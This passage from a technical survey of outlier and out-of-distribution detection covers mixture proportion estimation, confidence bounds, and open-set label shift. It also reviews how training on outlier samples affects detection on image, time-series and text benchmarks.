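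The lower bound requires neither irreducibility nor any other assumption about P and Q. If Q contains some of P, the true π is larger than the estimator's target, so the bound still holds. The bound also limits the share of false alarms among rejected inputs, which is (1 − π) times the false alarm rate, divided by the share of the batch rejected. For the detector that rejects 20% of the batch, π ≥ 0.158 means at most 21% of the rejected inputs are false alarms.

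If the lower bound is above zero, the developer can conclude with the chosen confidence that the batch contains outliers.

### Why there is no general upper bound

Suppose P is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and Q is uniform on the same interval except for a gap one millionth wide. Q is irreducible, because the gap is an anchor set. If a learner has 10,000 clean and 10,000 unlabeled inputs, the probability that any falls in the gap is at most 2%. If none does, the data have the same distribution whether π is 0, 0.5 or 1.

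An upper confidence bound that is valid for every P and Q must allow for π = 1 on such data, so it is useless. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no such bound can do better, except when P has no regions of arbitrarily small positive probability, as when the number of possible inputs is finite. Without further assumptions, a developer may therefore find strong evidence that a batch contains outliers, but never that it contains none.

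The same example rules out a universal rate of convergence. Any estimator gives nearly the same distribution of answers when π = 0 as when π = 1, so its average errors in the two cases add up to nearly 1, and at least one is about 1/2 or more. Narrowing the gap gives the same result for larger samples.

The estimator still converges for each fixed pair, but this is weaker than non-uniform learnability, where the learner can recognize when it has enough data. The learner can't do that here, because recognizing that its estimate is accurate would give it an upper bound on π.

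### Rates under stronger conditions

Scott (2015), in *A Rate of Convergence for Mixture Proportion Estimation*, proved the first rate for this problem. Scott assumed an anchor set that belongs to a suitable family of regions and has at least some fixed probability γ under P. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility*, give the resulting error of the estimator as of order

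√(ln(n)/n),

where n is the size of the smaller sample.

An anchor set S helps because T(S)/P(S) equals exactly 1 − π, so the learner only has to estimate two probabilities. If it knew an anchor set with γ = 0.1, 10,000 inputs of each kind would give an estimate of π = 0.2 with a standard error of about 0.036. With γ = 0.01, the standard error would be about 0.12. The learner usually doesn't know where the anchor set is, and the logarithm in the rate comes from having to search for it. The two equally wide bell curves have no anchor set, so this result gives no rate for them.

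The search is also slow. Even if the learner considers only balls, the computing time grows like the number of examples raised to the number of dimensions. *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari, 2016) introduced a faster method that tries candidate values of π. For each candidate π′, it subtracts (1 − π′)P from T and checks whether the remainder could be the outliers' share of T. In the example with uniform distributions, π′ = 0.1 leaves a density of 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 between 0 and 1, which is impossible. With π′ = 0.2 or more, the remainder is never negative.

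With finite samples, the method uses a kernel to measure how far each rescaled remainder is from the nearest valid probability distribution. The kernel compares distributions through the averages of many smooth functions. With unlimited data, this distance is zero for every candidate at or above the true π and grows as candidates fall below it, so the method estimates π by finding where the distance begins to rise.

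The error shrinks as 1/√n if some function in the kernel's family takes its minimum value on practically all outliers (Q) and has an average over ordinary inputs (P) that is higher by a fixed margin. The Gaussian kernels in the experiments of Ramaswamy and colleagues can't meet this condition if Q has a positive density throughout some region, because any function in their family that is constant on a region is constant everywhere. When there is an anchor set, such kernels can come arbitrarily close to meeting the condition, and the estimate still converges, but without a specific rate.

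The theory also requires a threshold for deciding when the distance has begun to rise, and the researchers set it by rules of thumb. On six standard datasets with 400 to 3,200 examples, their method did about as well as or better than three earlier methods, except on a dataset of mushrooms.

### Outliers in the clean sample

So far the clean sample has had no outliers, but suppose 5% of it are outliers, as are 20% of the batch. In a region where only P has mass, the batch then has 0.80/0.95 = 0.842 times the density of the clean sample. A learner that assumes the clean sample has no outliers will therefore estimate the batch's outlier share as 1 − 0.842 = 0.158.

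In their paper on label noise, Blanchard and colleagues show how to recover both shares. The learner also calculates the largest share of the batch distribution in the clean sample's distribution. That share is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25, the ratio of the clean sample's density to the batch's in a region that only Q reaches. Two equations then determine the two unknown shares, 5% and 20%. The method requires P and Q each to be irreducible with respect to the other. Two bell curves of equal width and different means meet both conditions, but if one curve is wider, only one condition holds.

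They developed this for particle detectors that must distinguish neutrons from gamma rays. Laboratories can't easily produce a pure sample of either, because nuclear fission emits both and background radiation adds more.

### When irreducibility fails

Without irreducibility, the usual estimators converge to π(1 − β), which is too low. In the reading with π = 0.4, β is 0.5, so they converge to 0.2. Yao and colleagues note that irreducibility is hard to check without a sample from Q. It fails, for example, if at least 1% of the batch inputs of each kind that P can produce are outliers.

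Their remedy, regrouping, counts the outliers in a small region A as ordinary inputs. The remaining outliers never fall in A, so A becomes an anchor set, and the new outlier share is π(1 − Q(A)). In the reading with π = 0.4, if A is the interval from 0 to 0.1, then Q(A) = 0.05 and the new share is 0.38, much closer to 0.4 than the original 0.2.

But doing this exactly requires adding outliers from A to the ordinary sample in the right proportion, which depends on π. In the reading with π = 0.2, A contains no outliers to add, although the data are the same. Any method gives the same estimate for both readings, so it must be wrong by at least 0.1 in one of them. Yao and colleagues report more accurate estimates than earlier methods on various real datasets, but regrouping can't remove the ambiguity in general.

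More information can. Let r(x) be the probability that a batch input at x is ordinary, which is (1 − π)p(x)/t(x). Rearranging this for any region A within the support of P gives

1 − π = (largest r in A) × (smallest t/p in A).

Irreducibility amounts to assuming that the largest r over the whole support is 1. Yilun Zhu and co-authors showed in 2023 that knowing the largest r in some region, whatever its value, is enough to identify π. For example, if an expert finds that 75% of the batch inputs between 0 and 1 are ordinary, then 1 − π = 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, so π = 0.4.

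Some methods avoid estimating π but still depend on a similar assumption. In *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019) train a classifier to estimate r directly. The data determine r only up to a constant factor, so they scale its largest value to 1. If the true largest value is 1 − η, they bound the resulting increase in risk by η, given unlimited data and a clean sample. η is 0.25 for the reading with π = 0.4 and 0.75 for the reading with π = 0.8. The classifier accepts numbers up to 1 in both cases. This is the best choice when π = 0.4, but when π = 0.8 it gives a risk 0.4 above the lowest possible.

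### Open-set label shift

An estimate of π can also be wrong if the mix of ordinary classes changes. Suppose a clean sample of skin photographs contains 50% hives, 30% shingles and 20% cellulitis, and the batch contains 20% hives, 30% shingles, 40% cellulitis and 10% some other disease. Assume that photographs of different diseases never look alike. The share of hives in the batch is only 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times that in the clean sample, so a learner that treats the three diseases as one fixed distribution estimates π as 0.6, although the true value is 0.1.

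Sanderson and Scott avoid this error by estimating the share of each known class separately. The shares are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which leaves 0.1 for the unseen class. The method works if, for each known class, no mixture of the other classes, including the unseen one, contains any share of that class. This holds if each class has some inputs that no other class can produce. Under this condition, they also construct a classifier whose risk approaches the lowest possible as the samples grow.

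They use Blanchard, Lee and Scott's estimator, which tends to overestimate the share of each known class because it gives a lower bound on the share of everything else. These errors add up across classes. With 100 known classes, an excess of 0.0005 in each reduces the estimated outlier share by 0.05, which would bring the estimate to zero at the median share in the benchmarks above.

Saurabh Garg, Sivaraman Balakrishnan and Zachary Lipton named this problem open-set label shift in 2022. They worked out when the data determine the class shares and built practical estimators from ordinary trained classifiers. Like Sanderson and Scott, they assume that the inputs within each known class keep the same distribution, so images from a new camera could still make the estimates wrong.

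### A guarantee from an upper bound on π

A developer who can't identify π may still know an upper limit on it. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, show that such a limit is enough to guarantee a low miss rate. They start with any detector that scores how unusual each input seems. For each threshold, they estimate the miss rate from the clean sample and the batch, using the formula at the start of this section. They then choose the threshold with the fewest false alarms among those whose estimated miss rate is at most a target m.

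If π is exact, the true miss rate is at most m + ε with probability at least 1 − δ once each sample contains more than

(1/2) × ln(2/(1 − √(1 − δ))) × ((2 − π)/(επ))²

inputs. For small π, this grows as 1/(ε²π²). With ε = δ = 0.05, it comes to about 71,000 for π = 0.2, 315,000 for π = 0.1 and 35 million for π = 0.01.

In practice, far fewer inputs than the formula requires may be enough. In an experiment on synthetic data with π = 0.1, 10,000 inputs of each kind and a target detection rate of 98%, the detector caught 97.5% of outliers on average over 100 runs. In 95 of those runs, it reached a detection rate for which the formula requires about 860,000 inputs. The detector often fell short of its target when outliers were rare and the samples small. With π = 0.01 and 100 inputs of each kind, it caught only 71% of outliers.

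If the developer supplies a limit above the true π, the guarantee still holds as long as the detector, at every threshold, accepts ordinary inputs at least as often as inputs from the batch. Liu and colleagues call this condition admissibility. It makes the estimated miss rate at least as high as the true one, so the chosen threshold is cautious. The developer can check admissibility on the samples, up to sampling error, because unlike irreducibility it involves only P and T.

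The extra caution can cause many false alarms. In the example where P is uniform on 0 to 1, Q is uniform on 1 to 2 and π = 0.2, suppose the target miss rate is 5%. A learner with unlimited data and the correct π accepts numbers up to 1.05 and raises no false alarms. If it uses a limit of 0.22 instead of the correct π, it accepts numbers only up to 0.55, and its false alarm rate is 45%. With a limit of 0.4, the rate is 90%. On six real datasets, overestimating π by between 0.002 and 0.01 raised the false alarm rate by between 1 and 34 percentage points.

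Blanchard, Lee and Scott showed that no method can estimate a tight upper bound on π for every P and Q from only a clean sample and an unlabeled batch. Liu and colleagues later hoped that someone would find a way to estimate a tight bound, but doing so in general requires labels or other knowledge. For example, if experts check 300 randomly chosen batch inputs and find no outliers, the developer can be 95% confident that π is at most 1%.

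As with other detectors trained on a batch, the guarantee covers only future outliers from the same Q, though their share may change.

### How many inputs reveal that outliers exist?

Deciding whether π is above zero seems easier than estimating it, but it can take almost as much data. Klüttermann and Müller (2025), in *Rare anomalies require large datasets*, ran more than three million statistical tests on 100 synthetic datasets. They trained five kinds of anomaly detector on clean data and used four standard tests to check whether a batch's scores differed from those of the clean data. They found that the batch size needed for a 50% chance of a significant result was about

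C/π²,

where C depended on the detector and ranged from about 2 to about 30. The choice of test made little difference. When both samples were small, the tests also reported many differences for batches that contained no outliers.

The square arises because outliers shift the average score of the batch by an amount proportional to π, while the average of N scores varies randomly by an amount proportional to 1/√N. The shift can be distinguished from this random variation only when N is large compared with 1/π².

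Klüttermann and Müller describe this as a limit on how rare anomalies can be before proving their existence becomes infeasible. But it doesn't apply to every method. If a detector has no false alarms, a single rejected input proves that the batch contains an outlier. If it also misses nothing, it needs only about 0.69/π inputs for a 50% chance of finding one:

| π | Score tests, C = 2 | Score tests, C = 30 | Perfect detector |
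|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 3,000 | 7 |
| 5% | 800 | 12,000 | 14 |
| 1% | 20,000 | 300,000 | 69 |
| 0.1% | 2 million | 30 million | 693 |

Such a detector exists for each of the 100 synthetic datasets, because the ordinary inputs fill regions that contain no anomalies. The large numbers therefore come from the detectors and the tests rather than from a limit set by the data. But growth of order 1/π² is unavoidable when q(x)/p(x) has a fixed upper limit. Any outlier could then also be an ordinary input, so outliers can be detected only through an excess of such inputs.

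## Do outlier samples help against unseen outliers in practice?

Training on outlier samples usually helps a detector catch unseen outliers, but it can make some unseen outliers harder to detect. The guarantees in earlier sections assume that ordinary inputs and outliers have disjoint supports, that outliers come from a limited set of types, or that the training outliers cover the regions where test outliers fall. Experiments can't fully verify these assumptions, but they show how detectors perform when training and test outliers differ.

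### Broad collections of outliers

The method of outlier exposure comes from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. They fine-tuned trained classifiers to give every class about the same probability on images from a large outlier collection. The detector then rejects inputs whose largest class probability is low. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the collection was 80 Million Tiny Images, a set of small photographs from the web, without the images that also appear in CIFAR. The test outliers came from other datasets. The table gives the average false alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of outliers:

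| Ordinary images | Without outlier exposure | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 200 kinds of object | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365, photographs of scenes | 63.5% | 28.2% |

These results don't show how much coverage of the test outliers the detectors needed. Removing CIFAR's own images from a web collection leaves many photographs of similar subjects, so the collection may well have covered some of the test outliers. The house-number detector gives better evidence of generalization, because it could detect emojis after training on natural photographs. Artificial outliers didn't work as well. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise, the classifier memorized the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before.

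Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, found that very few natural images can be enough as training outliers. They treated one of 30 ImageNet classes as ordinary and the rest as outliers, and repeated this for each class. The training outliers came from other ImageNet categories. A standard classifier trained to separate ordinary images from these outliers had an average AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.857 for the best earlier method. It still beat that method with only 64 training outliers. Even training outliers from a single class absent from the test gave surprisingly good results.

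This finding bears on the assumption that there is a finite set of outlier types. If every class were an unrelated type, like the missing numbers in earlier examples, 64 images could not help detect classes they don't represent. Ruff and colleagues suggest that the images help because each natural image contains informative features at several scales. Even slight blurring of the 64 training outliers quickly lowered the AUC. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, the standard classifier did worse than a method that keeps ordinary inputs in a compact region.

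Training details also mattered. An earlier team reported an AUC of 0.561 for a similar classifier with the same ImageNet data, while Ruff and colleagues obtained 0.975. They suspect the earlier team did not balance ordinary images and outliers in each training batch.

### Training outliers unlike the test outliers

Later experiments controlled more strictly how training and test outliers differ. The benchmark in *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses 158 datasets of measurements over time, such as heart recordings, sounds and movements. Each dataset serves in turn as the ordinary one. Outliers are called "near" if they are the same kind of signal as the ordinary data, and "far" otherwise. Detectors tested on near outliers are trained on far ones, and vice versa.

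The table gives the average miss rate of the paper's own method at a false alarm rate of 5%. UCR is an archive of single-channel signals, and UEA is one of multichannel signals:

| Training outliers | UCR, near | UCR, far | UEA, near | UEA, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.91% | 2.12% | 6.05% | 3.30% |
| From the opposite group | 12.56% | 1.90% | 4.94% | 4.21% |
| From the opposite group, with blended examples added | 12.54% | 1.92% | 4.88% | 3.03% |

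Training outliers helped in three of the four settings. In the fourth, the miss rate fell for all five main signal types but rose from 1.32% to 5.55% for a group of miscellaneous signals, which raised the average. Near outliers come from fewer datasets than far ones, so poor coverage is a plausible cause. Blending examples to make the training outliers more varied removed the increase.

The benefit also depended on the method. Plain outlier exposure, which used the largest class probability as its score, missed 72.6% of near outliers on UCR and 76.1% on UEA. A standard classifier with the same kind of score but no training outliers missed fewer, 67.0% on UCR and 62.5% on UEA.

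The benchmark may also overstate how well detection carries over between near and far outliers. It stretches or compresses outlier signals, and copies channels if there are too few, so that every outlier has the same shape as the ordinary data. Near and far outliers can share these alterations, so a detector might partly learn to recognize the alterations instead of the signals.

*AP-OOD* tests coverage with text by varying the number of auxiliary outliers from 0 to 10,000. Its detector examines the internal representations of a language model. For a model that summarizes BBC news articles, the outliers came from the web collection C4. The AUC rose with the number of outliers. With 10,000, the average miss rate over four test datasets fell from 4.67% to 0.11%, again at a false alarm rate of 5%. Most of the improvement was on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, where the miss rate fell from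 12.88% to 0.05%. Even the version without training outliers used some C4 text to choose its settings, so it didn't test learning from ordinary samples alone.

The results for English-to-French translation were less even. The researchers used 100,000 auxiliary outliers from another web collection, ParaCrawl:

| Test outliers | Miss rate without training outliers | Miss rate with training outliers |
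|---|---|---|
| Koran | 91.07% | 11.63% |
| Subtitles | 66.35% | 29.25% |
| Information technology | 21.85% | 16.89% |
| News, three datasets | 87.85% to 95.10% | 49.03% to 63.15% |
| Medical text | 61.55% | 79.79% |
| Legal text | 89.19% | 95.91% |
| Average of all eight datasets | 75.25% | 49.40% |

The average improved by about 26 percentage points, but detection of medical and legal text got worse. Another method, Deep SAD, also missed more medical and legal text than its counterpart trained without outliers. This suggests that the cause is the collection rather than one detector's design.

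In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 image classifier with outliers from TIN-597, a collection of photographs. They tested it on six datasets with unfamiliar content: CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, house numbers, textures, scenes and MNIST. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of them but not on MNIST. They attribute this to the large difference between handwritten digits and natural photographs. The bounded-ratio condition provides no guarantee against digits if the outlier collection gives them no probability, although the emoji result shows that a detector can sometimes do well without a guarantee.

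### Training on one or two types

Some developers have examples of only one or two outlier types. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, tested this case with six kinds of neural-network detector on three datasets. They treated one class as ordinary, trained with a second class as outliers, and tested on each remaining class at a fixed false alarm rate. They compared the results with those of a detector trained on ordinary data alone.

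In one experiment with Fashion-MNIST, tops were the ordinary class and shirts were the training outliers. Training on shirts helped the detector catch many more pullovers, which look like shirts, but it did about the same or much worse on items unlike shirts, such as boots. The effect was stronger on a dataset of radio spectrum misuse. After training on one type of misuse, the detector caught over 93% of that type and a similar one, up from almost none. The share it caught of two other types fell by more than half.

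Training outliers that looked very different from the ordinary class did little harm. When tops were the ordinary class and sneakers were the training outliers, the detector caught at least 80% of sneakers, sandals, boots and bags, and its performance on other classes changed little. When Ye and colleagues used both shirts and sneakers as training outliers, detection improved for most classes but worsened for trousers at all three mixing proportions they tried.

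The Neyman–Pearson criterion suggests an explanation. To catch shirts, the detector must reject the tops that look most like them, which uses up most of its permitted false alarms. It then has to accept other kinds of unusual inputs that it would otherwise have rejected. Sneakers are easy to separate from tops, so catching them uses few false alarms.

Lau and colleagues saw a similar failure with unseen types of network attack. Li and colleagues trained a network with keyboards and porcupines as the ordinary classes, and cups and skyscrapers as an additional "outlier" class. The network recognized bottles and cans as outliers but failed on hamsters and mice.

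Using one type of outlier to choose a detector's features can even make it worse at catching others. Li and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and kept only the 32 combinations of its internal features that varied most across ImageNet and one outlier set. A distance-based detector then got better at catching that set but much worse at catching textures and a collection of plants and animals.

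All these results are evidence against assuming that a few sampled outlier types can represent the rest. They don't contradict the theorems for a known list of types, which apply only when the test type is on the list or is a mixture of listed types.

### How many outliers a comparison needs

Ye and colleagues also prove how much data is enough to measure such gains and losses. Suppose a validation sample contains n inputs, a share π of them outliers, and we want to estimate the difference between two detectors' miss rates to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The main term of their sufficient sample size is 16 times the one Liu and colleagues derived for unlabeled mixtures. With π = 0.1 and ε = δ = 0.05, this term is about 5 million inputs, including 500,000 outliers.

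The number is so large because Ye and colleagues build on that bound even though they assume labels. With labels, we can count the outliers each detector catches. If both thresholds are fixed, then by Hoeffding's inequality (2/ε²) ln(2/δ) labeled outliers, or about 3,000, are enough.

A second term in their formula accounts for errors in setting the thresholds from ordinary data. As printed, this term shrinks as the thresholds become more sensitive to sampling error, but by their argument it should grow.

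The theorem is about evaluation and gives no guarantee for learning. It also assumes that the validation outliers follow the same distribution as the test outliers, and the developer in these experiments has no such sample. A developer who had 3,000 outliers from that distribution could train on some of them and avoid much of the problem.

### Effects on inputs the model should accept

Outlier exposure can also make a classifier worse at labeling inputs it should accept. Li and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 classifiers under covariate shift, where the appearance of inputs changes but the correct labels don't. The tests included photographs with noise, blur or fog, and photographs of the same classes from other collections. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy by over 10% across these datasets, and it also reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

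The time-series method lost some accuracy on ordinary data too. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 82.5 to 79.1 on UCR and from 81.7 to 80.7 on UEA. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the weight on outliers so that it had a negligible effect on accuracy. For images, they used the same weight as Li and colleagues, 0.5, but fine-tuned for 10 epochs (passes through the training data) rather than training for 100, which may explain part of the difference.

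These losses come from using one network for both classification and detection, so they are not evidence about disjoint supports, outlier types or coverage. A separate detector would leave the classifier's labels unchanged, though it might still reject a blurred cat that the classifier could have labeled correctly. The theory treats every input as coming from either P or Q, so the developer must first decide which of them should include blurred cats.

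### Unfamiliar classes among the ordinary ones

Many researchers test detectors by holding out one class of a dataset as the outliers and training on the others. *Testing the Test* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such tests measure anything consistent. The researchers held out each class of three image datasets in turn, trained three standard detectors only on the remaining classes, and used them to score the images. They repeated this with images compressed by a neural network.

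The table shows how often an image's nearest neighbors belonged to another class and how often the AUC fell below 0.5, which means that the detector tended to rank outliers as more ordinary than ordinary images. The last column is the share of held-out classes that did not follow the more common direction, including those with an AUC close to 0.5:

| Images | Neighbors from another class | AUC below 0.5 | Not in the more common direction |
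|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, pixels | 24% | 3% | 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST, compressed | 23% | 23% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, pixels | 76% | 43% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10, compressed | 79% | 50% | 50% |
| Imagenette, pixels | 78% | 43% | 63% |
| Imagenette, compressed | 84% | 50% | 63% |

Reversing the scores would not solve the problem, because it would improve detection for some held-out classes and worsen it for others. Suppose a detector gives each image the same score whichever class we hold out. For any two classes, the chance that a random image from the first scores higher than one from the second and the chance of the reverse add up to 1, counting ties as half. If the classes are equally common, the average AUC over all held-out classes is therefore 0.5. A detector can exceed this average only if its scores change when a class is left out of training.

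Ascárate and colleagues attribute the instability to overlap between the held-out class and the ordinary ones. This overlap is relevant to the assumption that the supports are disjoint, but nearest neighbors cannot test that assumption. If ordinary inputs are even numbers and outliers are odd numbers, every number's nearest neighbors belong to the other group, even though the supports are disjoint.

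There is good evidence that CIFAR-10's classes overlap little. Ruff and colleagues treated each class in turn as ordinary and the other nine as outliers, and their classifier averaged an AUC of 0.961. Holding out one class as the outlier swaps the roles of the same two distributions, so the best possible AUC is the same. The detectors in the newer study did much worse because they had no information about where the held-out class lay. Garov and Chaudhuri's gapped intervals present the same difficulty.

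Overlap is more plausible in a network's internal features, because the network may discard details that distinguish the outliers. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, and it labeled 95% of images correctly. Dogs had almost the same internal features as cats, and a distance-based detector had an AUC of only 0.537.

Larger networks reduced this problem but did not remove it. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the networks' features to separate ImageNet images from similar but unfamiliar ones. Even with the largest network, its AUC was below 0.95. They call the remaining error irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier might do better on the same features. The result still weakens Garov and Chaudhuri's suggestion that a suitably trained network may separate ordinary inputs from outliers well.

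### What a benchmark can establish

A benchmark samples only a few outlier distributions, so success on any number of benchmarks cannot confirm a guarantee over all distributions, though failure on a single one can disprove it. *AP-OOD* acknowledges that a large portion of plausible outliers remains untested.

The earlier check with 59 randomly drawn types supports a weaker claim, about most types in a population. Li and colleagues used six datasets with unfamiliar content. With only six randomly drawn types, the claim would cover just 61% of the population at 95% confidence. Researchers choose datasets that are available and convenient instead of drawing them at random, so even this claim doesn't follow.

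Datasets that resemble one another provide less evidence than the same number of independent types. The 158 time-series datasets include CricketX, CricketY and CricketZ, and several versions of GunPoint. A detector that catches one dataset in either group will probably catch the others in that group.
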